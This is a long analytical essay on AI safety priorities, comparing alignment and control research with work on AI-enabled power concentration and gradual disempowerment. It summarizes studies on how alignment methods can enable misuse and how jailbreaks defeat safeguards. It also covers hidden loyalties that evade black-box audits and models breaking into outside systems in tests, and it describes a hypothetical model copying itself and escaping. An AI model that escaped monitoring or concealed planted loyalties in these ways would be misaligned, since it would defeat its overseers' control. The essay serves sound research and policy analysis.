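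Davidson expects AI to help with alignment too. He imagines millions of superintelligent AI systems working on it for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. To protect people's incomes, he also suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the annual return. Citizens would have an income without needing a new government payment every year, although they would still need the government to protect their investments.

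Forethought expects aligned superintelligence to solve some, but not all, of the problems it would create. Its examples of problems that would remain include deciding who gets newly valuable resources in space. Countries may find it easier to agree on this before anyone knows who will get there first, and an AI that arrives afterward can't restore that uncertainty.

A more basic objection is that aligned AI helps the people who command it, and those people may cause the harm. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex, whose AI systems run much of the US government's decision-making by the 2030s. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the proposal fails after the government's AI produces economic models that predict collapse. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, but those advisers come from the same two companies and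 argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. The citizens ask AI for help, as the argument for delegation assumes they will, but the advisers serve the companies instead.

The people in command might also disagree with one another. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI while officials argue over whether to tell it to care about world peace or to put the nation first. The AI receives a confused mix of both, and factions keep trying to rewrite the instructions. Eventually it concentrates on strengthening one part of the power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

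Davidson takes part of this objection seriously. He considers a future in which companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and honest answers embarrass the seller. He finds this coherent but not very likely, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and the companies' own employees would want honest advice. Such advice would help executives and officials who are about to make a mistake, but it would do less for citizens whose leaders harm them knowingly. Delegation is therefore a good reason to postpone work on problems that powerful people will want solved, but not work on preventing a coup.

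### Who else is working on it

Unions defend workers, civil rights groups sue over discrimination, and journalists and election officials fight misinformation. Many of them would work on the effects of AI even if the field of AI safety didn't exist. But very few people work on preventing an AI takeover. If an extra person usually achieves more where fewer people are already working, safety researchers should leave these other harms to others and work on takeover.

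The field is small. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A later analysis put the number at 1,100 in 2025, counting only people at organizations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours suspects that the true figure is now a few thousand, not all of whom work on takeover. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

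If we count only the people working on harms that could be permanent, however, neglectedness favors work on obedient AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens on each of many other AI risks. Hadshar knows of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time. If "a few dozen" means 40, alignment and control has 25 times as many people.

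Another way of counting could reverse the result. Hadshar notes that many people in government, law, universities and civil society work on concentrated power in general. A lawyer who defends the independence of the courts may make an AI-backed coup harder without ever thinking about AI. But we could also add the engineers who train commercial chatbots to follow instructions to the alignment total. The count depends on whether we include everyone whose work helps or only those who have the particular danger in mind. (The funding figures have the same difficulty.)

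80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but Hadshar advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because badly executed plans could backfire. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed loss of control and extreme power concentration as "core problems", and gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse as "emerging priorities".

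### What a new researcher could start on tomorrow

A grant does more good if someone can say what it will pay for, and alignment researchers often can. They can test whether two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question help a person judge an answer she couldn't check alone. They can leave fake passwords in an AI's workspace and see whether it tries to use them. They can also deliberately train a small model to have a dangerous habit, then see whether safety training removes it. 80,000 Hours lists these and many other technical approaches.

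Gradual disempowerment has no comparable list. Kulveit and colleagues propose research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping whole networks of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human values, but this is closer to a research field than a specific experiment. 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment says it is unclear which interventions would work best, and suggests that understanding the problem better may be the most useful work.

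In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one reader asked roughly what fraction of work should go to gradual disempowerment and what fraction to a "treacherous turn". The reader also offered an argument against starting early on gradual disempowerment, but was unsure it was right. It imagined a tiny group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of around 2020. The reader asked whether this group could have prevented either with a mediocre reputation and about $0.1 billion a year, given that people in 2020 could see both problems and still failed to solve them.

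Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, replied but did not give a fraction. He called gradual disempowerment less "shovel-ready" and suggested that the question might matter less than it seemed, because gradual disempowerment could be part of the alignment problem or an extension of it. On this view, AI aligned with a person or organization would at some point start working on the problem for them. This is close to the argument for delegation, although Duvenaud has also said that loyal AI advisers may fail when a problem requires many people to cooperate.

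The philosopher William MacAskill didn't respond to the 1990 example, but his experience suggests an answer. He attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, when almost nobody worked on AI takeover. He told 80,000 Hours that he now works on other neglected consequences of advanced AI partly because he saw how much the early work on misalignment achieved. Early researchers can decide which questions others in their field study, and that can matter more than adding one more experiment once the field is established.

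However, MacAskill's example is a young field that grew, and we hear less about those that didn't. Nor does the example show that a young field can use a lot of money. Research on gradual disempowerment might benefit greatly from 20 more good researchers and hardly at all from $100 million. Readiness therefore seems a better reason to give alignment most of a large budget than to give the other field nothing.

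Some work on obedient AI is more developed. Hadshar thinks that auditing for hidden loyalties and improving security inside AI companies are both quite tractable, but she is less hopeful about changing the economic forces that concentrate power.

### If only a few years remain

Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the AI safety field for the research group Rethink Priorities, gave a 25–75% chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. By "transformative" he meant capable enough to change society radically. An earlier arrival would probably make both an AI takeover and a coup more likely, because researchers would have had less time to prevent them, but it would not make either more permanent.

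Short timelines strengthen the case for dealing with sudden dangers before slow ones. A treaty or reform that needs 10 years of preparation may already be too late. Delegation becomes more tempting because capable AI helpers arrive sooner, but also riskier because people have less time to decide who will command them. The number of people in a field becomes a weaker guide to where resources should go, since a newcomer who needs five years of training may finish after the important decisions. Readiness matters more, though this doesn't favor everything that alignment researchers do. Dickens thinks the large majority of current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is at least two decades away.

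Dickens used short timelines to argue against working directly on several other dangers, including gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse. He argued that if transformative AI can help solve these problems, starting now has little benefit, and if it can't, people have almost no hope of solving them in time. He recognized that people might have just enough time to succeed if they started now but not if they waited, but he thought this unlikely because it required such specific timing.

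The dilemma seems too strict, because people can reduce a problem without solving it completely. A law requiring audits of military AI might take two years to pass and prevent only some coups. The dilemma also applies to alignment. If AI can do alignment research, today's researchers can wait, and if it can't, a few years may not be enough. Dickens himself believes researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment.

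Dickens concluded that people worried about takeover should do more advocacy. He argued that companies and philanthropists already pay for a lot of technical research, and that several grantmakers look for neglected ideas within it. Companies also spend money on policy, but mostly to oppose safety regulation. More people work on policy research than on advocacy, with three governance researchers for every advocate by one estimate from LinkedIn data. Dickens wanted more people to talk to lawmakers about extinction and to draft bills for them to sponsor. He thought such laws were achievable because the public supported regulation and California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because of a veto.

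Dickens chose to work on the same danger as most alignment researchers but chose a different way to reduce it. Someone worried about power concentration can also choose between different ways to reduce that danger.

| | Technical research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | Test whether a model tries to escape its monitoring | Persuade lawmakers to restrict the most dangerous AI development |
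| **Power concentration** | Audit a model for hidden loyalty to one person | Campaign for a law that forbids military AI to obey illegal orders |

A funder who accepts every argument for putting takeover first could therefore decide against paying for more alignment research. Advocacy also has risks. Dickens believes that campaigners who stressed how important AI would be encouraged people to build it faster, and some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default. He favors slowing AI development partly because a delay would give people more time to work on every other danger, including those from obedient AI. He is quite uncertain about setting those dangers aside, and describes them as arguably as important as alignment and much more neglected.

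## The argument that better alignment makes misuse of power easier

Even a funder who could pay for both kinds of research might find that they conflict, because success at alignment could give the president in the opening example a more reliable army.

### The dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

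1. An AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity if it, or the people directing it, wanted to.
2. A misaligned AGI has goals that its designers didn't intend. Power helps with almost any goal, so the AGI may well try to take power from humanity.
3. An aligned AGI does what its operators want, so its operators could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Operators can carry out a long plan for domination only if the AGI follows their orders reliably, which a badly misaligned AGI would not do.
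5. Success at alignment therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely, but makes domination by people more likely.

The half of the argument about aligned AGI builds on earlier work by Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. A group with a near-monopoly on such an AGI could have far more power than any existing technology provides. Friederich thought this danger would last as long as the AGI did, because even well-meaning operators can change their minds or hand control to someone worse.

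Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, made a similar argument about language agents, which use a language model to think and keep their goals and plans in text files that people can read. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had recommended such agents because they should be easier to align. For example, a user can tell one to organize a Valentine's Day party without having to define a successful party mathematically. Yum replied that terrorists and rogue states would find them easier to align too. Being able to check an AI's reasoning could also lead an organization to pursue a biological weapon when it would otherwise have held back for fear that the AI would make a mistake.

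### Ways out in principle

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff that depends on context, because each half of the dilemma has exceptions.

A misaligned AGI might not try to seize power. Its goal might be limited, more like "have fun tonight" than "maximize pleasure", or it might act on habits without planning toward any single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find these possibilities only mildly reassuring, because planning is so useful that an AGI would probably do it, and training might reward power-seeking habits even in an AGI that doesn't plan. They compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth, who could enslave us and whose intentions are unknown.

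Whether an aligned AGI endangers people depends partly on whom it is aligned with. An AGI that serves one general leaves everyone else vulnerable, whereas one that serves every being whose interests matter morally doesn't ignore anyone's interests. So the definition of alignment doesn't by itself imply that aligned AGI is dangerous.

How long the alignment lasts also matters. A *statically* aligned AI has goals that match its operator's now, while a *dynamically* aligned AI's goals change with its operator's. If a general wants to defend the capital in March and seize it in June, a dynamically aligned AI would help with both, but a statically aligned one would keep defending the capital. But it would also keep fighting if the general decided to surrender, which would be a loss of control.

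Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making the AI reliable enough for a long conspiracy. It could also lead to both misuse and loss of control, if the AI obeyed long enough to help with one massacre and then escaped.

These possibilities show that lowering one risk doesn't necessarily raise the other, but not that anyone will build AI this way. A commenter on *The Alignment Trap*, an online essay about the same problem, argued that almost any technique for giving an AGI good values would work even better for making it follow instructions. The project's leaders would then have little reason to choose the riskier option of letting it serve everyone.

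### The methods one by one

Whether alignment makes misuse easier in practice depends on the methods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined several of them.

**Learning from feedback.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the second model. Another, constitutional AI, replaces the human judgments with an AI's.

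Companies typically use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to everyone, including a poisoner, and harmlessness is supposed to make it refuse the poisoner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this training plausibly makes catastrophic misuse more likely, because the harmlessness is fragile. Users get around it with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and a small amount of further training can remove it. A model not trained to be helpful or honest would arguably be much less dangerous, even without safeguards. The inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

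In **representation engineering**, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen it to make the model more honest. Someone could use the same method to make a model more deceptive or more willing to seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausibly also raises the risk of misuse, because it offers such fine control.

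How much a method helps bad actors depends on who can use it. Anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak, but retraining a model with RLHF requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which for now only the developer has, unless the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or someone steals them.

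A corrigible AI lets people correct its goals. This is valuable if training went wrong, but it also means a new owner can replace a harmless goal with a harmful one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore count corrigibility among the safety efforts that could make misuse easier.

Robustness research tries to keep a model's behavior stable when it meets unusual situations or people trying to trick it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give it one of their most favorable verdicts because it could prevent jailbreaks and doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the AI's goals. But they mention that people may be unable to redirect a perfectly robust AI whose goals were badly chosen. A robust AI army would also be harder for a dictator's opponents to trick into standing down.

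**AI control** methods are meant to stop an AI from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider them promising and suggest that they could also help prevent human misuse if the monitoring recorded who was using the AI and how. But a government could abuse those records to watch its critics.

These judgments are based on how the methods work and on how easily people have defeated existing safeguards. No experiment has measured how much easier RLHF would make a coup, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their conclusions are speculative.

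Evidence about dangerous uses of AI doesn't settle the question either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. Company reports from 2025 contain some evidence that newer models help more. But these models also know more and reason better, so we can't tell from the reports how much of the extra danger comes from alignment.

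### Could alignment do more harm than good?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that a method can make misuse easier and still be worth using. Yum is more pessimistic, at least about language agents, and suggests that the harms of these agents probably outweigh their benefits. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could be irreversible. Criminals can also deploy AI without the tests that a hospital's system must pass, and it is generally easier to do damage than to maintain something good.

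Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replied that this is the wrong comparison. Cancer detection and surveillance will both improve whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they should count only to the extent that alignment changes them. Yum's list of possible harms also left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main harm alignment research is meant to prevent.

Yum argued that misaligned AI often fails harmlessly, as when a virtual assistant gave an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replied that people who fear misalignment are worried about advanced systems that competently do unintended things. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during security tests are a better example of this than the virtual assistant.

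The right comparison is between the world with alignment research and the world without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the research there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance that a small group permanently dominates everyone else. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If the research cuts the takeover risk to 5% but doubles the domination risk to 10%, the chance of avoiding both rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. The research would do more harm than good only if it raised the domination risk above 20%, since 0.95 × 0.8 is again 76%.

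This argument treats harm from obedient AI and AI takeover as equally bad, which people dispute. *The Alignment Trap* argues that many efforts to make AI controllable may be hastening a new kind of social control, and that they also speed up AI development by making AI more profitable. It suggests that slowing AI down may be wiser than making it safer, and that researchers should consider keeping alignment techniques private.

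One critic replied that most of this applies equally to misaligned AI, which would gain power for itself and could coordinate with its own copies. The critic also doubted that companies would stop building more powerful AI just because they couldn't make it obey, and thought that people using AI to gain power is probably less bad than AI gaining power for itself, though it depends on the people. Another commenter feared that a regime which no longer needed its citizens' labor could torture many of them, but still thought more human control over AI was better on balance.

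The proposal for secrecy has another problem. If AI companies kept their alignment techniques to themselves, foreign dictators might find them harder to copy, but the companies would have even more power over everyone else.

### AI that refuses

A president's plan to use AI soldiers against a crowd fails if they refuse to fire. Anthropic is trying to give its AI, Claude, limits of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses the document in training. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." The constitution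 also bans Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, according to an analysis from the University of Oxford.

One objection is that anyone who has the model's weights can train it to stop refusing. That could be almost anyone if the weights are public, and otherwise the company, a thief, or a government that takes over the company. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the danger of powerful AI aligned with malicious people the "bad principal problem" (a principal is the person an agent works for). It suggests denying such people access to large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models. These measures might stop a terrorist group, but a president may already control the clusters.

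Refusals could still make a coup harder. The president would need engineers to retrain his AI soldiers, and the engineers could stall, leak the plan or refuse, though they would be a much smaller obstacle than a human army.

An AI that also resisted retraining would protect people better against the president, but it would be harder to correct if its own values were wrong. If a fault in training taught it that every tax was theft, for example, it would refuse to work for the tax office and resist the engineers who tried to fix it. Anthropic's constitution tries to avoid this by asking Claude not to resist the company's decisions about shutdown and retraining. Claude may therefore refuse to join a coup, but it is not supposed to stop Anthropic from retraining it to join one.

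Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that an AI's tendency to preserve its own goals, a known risk factor for takeover, may also make some kinds of misuse harder. They want researchers to find out whether it can hinder misuse without adding too much takeover risk. They also note that making AI less autonomous reduces the danger of misalignment but removes its ability to resist misuse.

### Who writes the rules

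Even if an AI refused every illegitimate order, someone would have to decide which orders were illegitimate. Barak, who works on alignment at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, raises this problem in a personal essay, *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026). He is glad that the constitution addresses the risk of people using AI to seize power, but thinks it relies too much on Claude's judgment. He argues that one of the main benefits of rules is that people can debate them, decide on them, and then follow them even if they disagree. He wants an AI to use moral intuition as a judge does, to interpret existing rules in unforeseen situations without making up its own.

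In a disputed election, both candidates may claim to have won. If the army's AI decides for itself which of them is legitimate, it has in effect chosen the president. If it has to follow the supreme court's ruling, people make the choice, though this doesn't help if one candidate has already packed the court.

Publishing an AI's rules also doesn't mean that the public wrote them. According to the University of Oxford analysis, the 2023 version of Claude's constitution referred to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the 2026 version doesn't explicitly mention human rights.

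In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak argues for obedient AI partly on the grounds that people would lose little by it. He sees intelligence and obedience as separate qualities, so a perfectly obedient AI could still cure cancer. He thinks the world could cope with some AI that obeys bad people, as long as the vast majority of AI computing power serves responsible people and society strengthens its defenses.

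Barak thinks that stopping people from using AI to establish a tyranny will ultimately depend more on human decisions and institutions than on how models behave. He wants people to make the important decisions, not merely approve what the AI suggests. Citizens should be able to obtain a government AI's instructions and messages through freedom-of-information requests, and an honest, law-abiding AI wouldn't try to hide them. He also thinks our freedoms would be more likely to survive if AI matured in commercial use before governments relied on it.

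*The Alignment Trap* starts from a similar fear, that a ruler with AI would not have to worry, as Stalin did, about whether his subordinates were loyal. The essay leans toward slowing AI down, while Barak would build obedient AI and constrain the people who use it. Barak's plan depends on responsible people holding most of the computing power, and a coup could change that.

Barak and Anthropic disagree mainly over how far an AI should rely on its own judgment, a smaller difference than the words "obedience" and "refusal" suggest. Barak proposes that governments' AI put the constitution and the law above officials, and such an AI would also refuse to keep the defeated president in office. The president could retrain either kind of AI.

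### Which research carries the cost

A commenter on *The Alignment Trap* suggested two ways in which safety research could make power grabs more likely. It might help people seize power more than it helps prevent an AI takeover. It might also reassure people who want to use AI to seize power but hold back because they fear losing control of the AI.

Research that demonstrates how AI can go wrong does neither, and might even deter them. The commenter thought AI control was also fairly safe. It could in principle reassure the wrong people, but probably few of them would have been worried enough to slow down without it. By contrast, methods that make AI follow instructions more exactly, or make its goals easier to change, directly help any operator. Robustness has a smaller downside, which depends on whose goals the AI has when it becomes hard to redirect.

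The research that most clearly makes misuse easier is often research that companies will pay for anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have a financial incentive to align AI with their users, since customers pay more for AI that does what they want. A foundation that declined to fund better instruction-following would therefore probably prevent little misuse, but it would also lose little safety, and it could spend the money on work that companies have less reason to support.

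Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose one such program, which they call "worst-case AI safety". Researchers would look for ways to reduce the risk of takeover without giving anyone fine control over an AI's behavior. They also want alignment papers to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the method. And they want safety testers to consider misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

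They are more optimistic about governance, because measures such as outside risk assessments and legal liability rarely reduce one danger while increasing the other. Rules about publishing model weights are an exception. Publishing them helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolize powerful AI, but it also lets far more people remove a model's safeguards.

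## The argument that reducing one danger reduces the other

Some people think that work that reduces one of these dangers also reduces the other, either because the two are causally linked or because one project can guard against both. The second reason can be true without the first. For example, an outside auditor could find that one model discriminates and that another tries to escape, even though discrimination doesn't cause escapes.

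### Present AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) maps ways ordinary AI might contribute to a global catastrophe. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is a common example. Humanity might survive the war, but the war could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

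The map begins with AI that existed in 2022 or that developers were clearly about to build. It runs through the effects on social media, cybersecurity, and relations among states, companies and citizens, and ends at six possible catastrophes: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental collapse, natural disasters, permanent repression, and misaligned AGI.

Only one arrow on the map leads directly to misaligned AGI, and it comes from an arms race. The other effects contribute indirectly, by using up resources or by making political decisions worse in general. The map therefore supports taking present AI seriously better than it supports treating present harms as the main cause of a takeover.

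Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that relations between states may be especially important to study, because they affect five of the six catastrophes. But they call such conclusions "speculative at best", since they have no estimate of the strength of any arrow in their diagram.

A funder needs to know how much reducing one danger reduces the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 12% if countries race to build AI and 8% if they don't, and that the chance of a race is 50%. The overall chance of a takeover is then 10%. A diplomatic program that cuts the chance of a race to 40% lowers the chance of a takeover to 9.6%. If spending the same money on alignment would lower it to 9%, alignment is the better way to prevent takeovers, though the program may still be a good way to prevent wars.

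Harm from obedient AI could lead to a takeover in at least four ways. People could give AI authority too early, competition could lead developers to test less, false information could confuse the public, and institutions could become too weak to respond. Each route takes several steps, and some steps are much less certain than others.

### Authority handed over too early

An organization gives a job to an obedient AI, which does it well. People stop checking its work closely and let it act without approval. Later they replace it with a more capable model, which gets the same passwords and permissions. If the new model has goals that nobody intended, it doesn't have to break in. (If every model stays obedient, the result may be gradual disempowerment instead.)

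Organizations sometimes trust AI too early. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give the example of the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgment with AI to be more efficient. The authority relied on the AI's risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

Testing an AI before giving it authority may not be enough, because the AI may behave differently at work. For example, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied whether models that behave well alone also behave well in teams.

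In the main experiment, AI agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach the safety goal, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

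Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers ran most setups about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the difference was about one point.

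To find out why, the researchers had another AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than the single agent to do these things. When agents in a team did see a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, the three recorded behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

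The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one coder responsible for its overall safety, with permission to change any file. Having the agents review one another's work or use a group chat did not reliably help.

The results are less clear outside the sepsis task. A second task was to build a news recommender that balanced gaining views against limiting misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. A third experiment, on consulting proposals, found a clear gap with the older Opus 4.1 but smaller ones with most other models. All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. They also did not control which teams tested their programs, so the 84% figure does not prove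 that a lack of testing caused the harm.

The experiment supports the early part of this route, since it shows that a good record in one setting can mislead the people who decide how much authority to give an AI. It does not support the last step, from a neglected check to a seizure of power, because the agents did harm by staying within their assigned tasks, which is almost the opposite of seeking power. The remedy could make that step easier, since a safety lead that can change any file can do more damage if it is misaligned.

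### Competition that cuts testing

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map links only an arms race directly to misaligned AGI. Obedient AI makes money or gives an army an advantage, so every developer fears that a rival will get ahead. One of them then shortens its safety tests and deploys a misaligned system that longer tests would have caught.

There is some evidence that competition makes companies less careful. According to Brauner and Chan, Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that a drive to win the "AI arms race" led to suicides and other harm among ChatGPT users.

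Enough testing will probably reveal that a chatbot insults people, but a model that hides its goals might pass a six-month test as easily as a six-week one. The argument assumes that the tests skipped in a race would have worked, which is doubtful. If they wouldn't have, a slower race helps only if researchers use the extra time to invent better tests.

Developers can also resist the pressure to race, at least for a while. In September 2026, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, but if it did, legal action over present harms slowed the development of more dangerous systems, as people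 who make this argument would expect.

### Damaged public information

Recommendation systems promote angry and misleading content because it holds people's attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this makes voters more polarized and legislators less willing to compromise. Fake videos and recordings add to the problem and also let a guilty person dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

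Suppose an engineer leaks a recording that shows a model copying itself to outside computers. The company says the recording is fake, half the public believes the company, and the legislature cannot agree to investigate. The model stays in use and eventually escapes permanently.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's main evidence concerns dangers other than AI takeover, such as the false claims about vaccines that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Misinformation is particularly harmful in a pandemic because millions of people have to cooperate by wearing masks or getting vaccinated. A few engineers can shut down a model without anyone else's help, and they can learn what it did from its logs instead of social media. It is hard to see how public confusion would lead these engineers to make the wrong decision.

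Public opinion matters more if the engineers know about the danger but their company refuses to act. Then the government has to force the company to act, and voters may have to force the government. But a confused public is dangerous here only if several other safeguards have already failed, so this seems the weakest of the four routes.

### Institutions too weak to respond

AI companies could become so rich and useful that governments find it hard to regulate them. In 2021 the Australian government proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted news outlets on its site in Australia, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. They eventually reached an agreement with the government, so the dispute shows that technology companies can bargain hard with a government, but not that they can ignore it. A government that depended on a company's AI to run its tax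 system or its army would have less bargaining power. If that company's next model began to escape control, officials might be unable to order the company to shut it down.

An institution can have enough authority and still fail. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned the day before that the seals could fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then gave in to pressure from NASA officials and overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its own engineers put the figure at about 1 in 100. Price wrote that institutions with the authority to weigh such warnings did not yet exist for AI.

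The least certain step is that a stronger institution would have recognized the danger and acted. Present harms could also make institutions either weaker or stronger. A scandal can lead to a new law or regulator, and people who have seen AI hurt children may be more willing to restrict the next model. In that case, some present harms would make a takeover less likely. A funder therefore can't assume that preventing present harms always helps prevent a takeover, though this is no reason to tolerate them.

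### From fear of takeover to concentrated power

The causal link can also run the other way. Suppose an AI escapes and does serious damage. The government decides that advanced AI is too dangerous for private companies and allows only one secret national project to build it. With no domestic rival to race against, the project may be more careful. But whoever commands it now has the most powerful AI in the country, and nobody outside the project can see what that AI is for, which would help the president in the opening example.

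The step from "we need to control AI" to "one group needs to control AI" is questionable. A government could instead set the same limit for every developer, including itself, and let outsiders inspect them all. But someone would still have to enforce the limit. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor the use of large amounts of computing power as part of stronger democratic oversight, but a government could use the same monitoring to find and shut down its opponents' AI.

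There is little evidence about how often fear of AI leads to concentrated power. One possible case is an antitrust suit from September 2026, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paying subscribers. Even if the accusation is true, overcharging customers involves far less power than ruling them. But the case does show a real conflict, because an agreement to slow down could both relieve the pressure to cut testing and protect the largest companies from competition.

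This route depends on how afraid people are, which may have little to do with how dangerous AI is. Two projects that both aim to prevent a takeover could therefore have opposite effects on power concentration. Alignment research that made AI safer could weaken the excuse for emergency powers, while a campaign that frightened people without making AI safer could strengthen it.

### Projects that work on both

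Brauner and Chan, who helped organize the 2023 statement on extinction risk, argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what its designers intend. Their example is a health system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. The other common cause is competition combined with weak accountability.

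The health care AI system is a good example of present harm, but not of harm from obedient AI, because it didn't do what its designers wanted. Competition and weak accountability are more plausible causes of both dangers. Whether a project reduces both depends on its details.

Searching a military AI for a hidden loyalty that someone planted involves much of the same work as searching it for a goal that arose by accident in training. The first search may prevent a coup, and the second may help prevent an AI takeover.

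Searching for a planted loyalty differs in some ways from searching for an accidental goal. Only a few people are in a position to corrupt an army's AI, so an auditor can test how it treats each of them, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. But a person who plants a loyalty can also tamper with the evidence. *Narrow loyalties*, which affect a model only in limited circumstances, can escape audits that examine its behavior from the outside, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Audits for hidden loyalties also don't help against a president whose AI is openly loyal to him.

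Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already revealed bias in facial recognition, and they expect audits to catch future systems that undermine human control or copy themselves. Auditors need different tests for bias and for these behaviors, but both sets of tests can share a legal right to examine the model, a secure facility and staff whom the company doesn't employ. Suppose a secure facility costs $5 million and each set of tests costs $1 million. Running both sets in one facility would cost $7 million, compared with $12 million in two separate facilities.

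Incident reports are more useful against loss of control than against harm from obedient AI. When a company's AI does something the company didn't want, other companies can use the report to look for the same fault. Reports can also reveal misuse by customers. But a ruler who orders an AI to arrest the opposition won't report it for obeying. To catch him, a reporting system would need to protect employees who report their own leaders.

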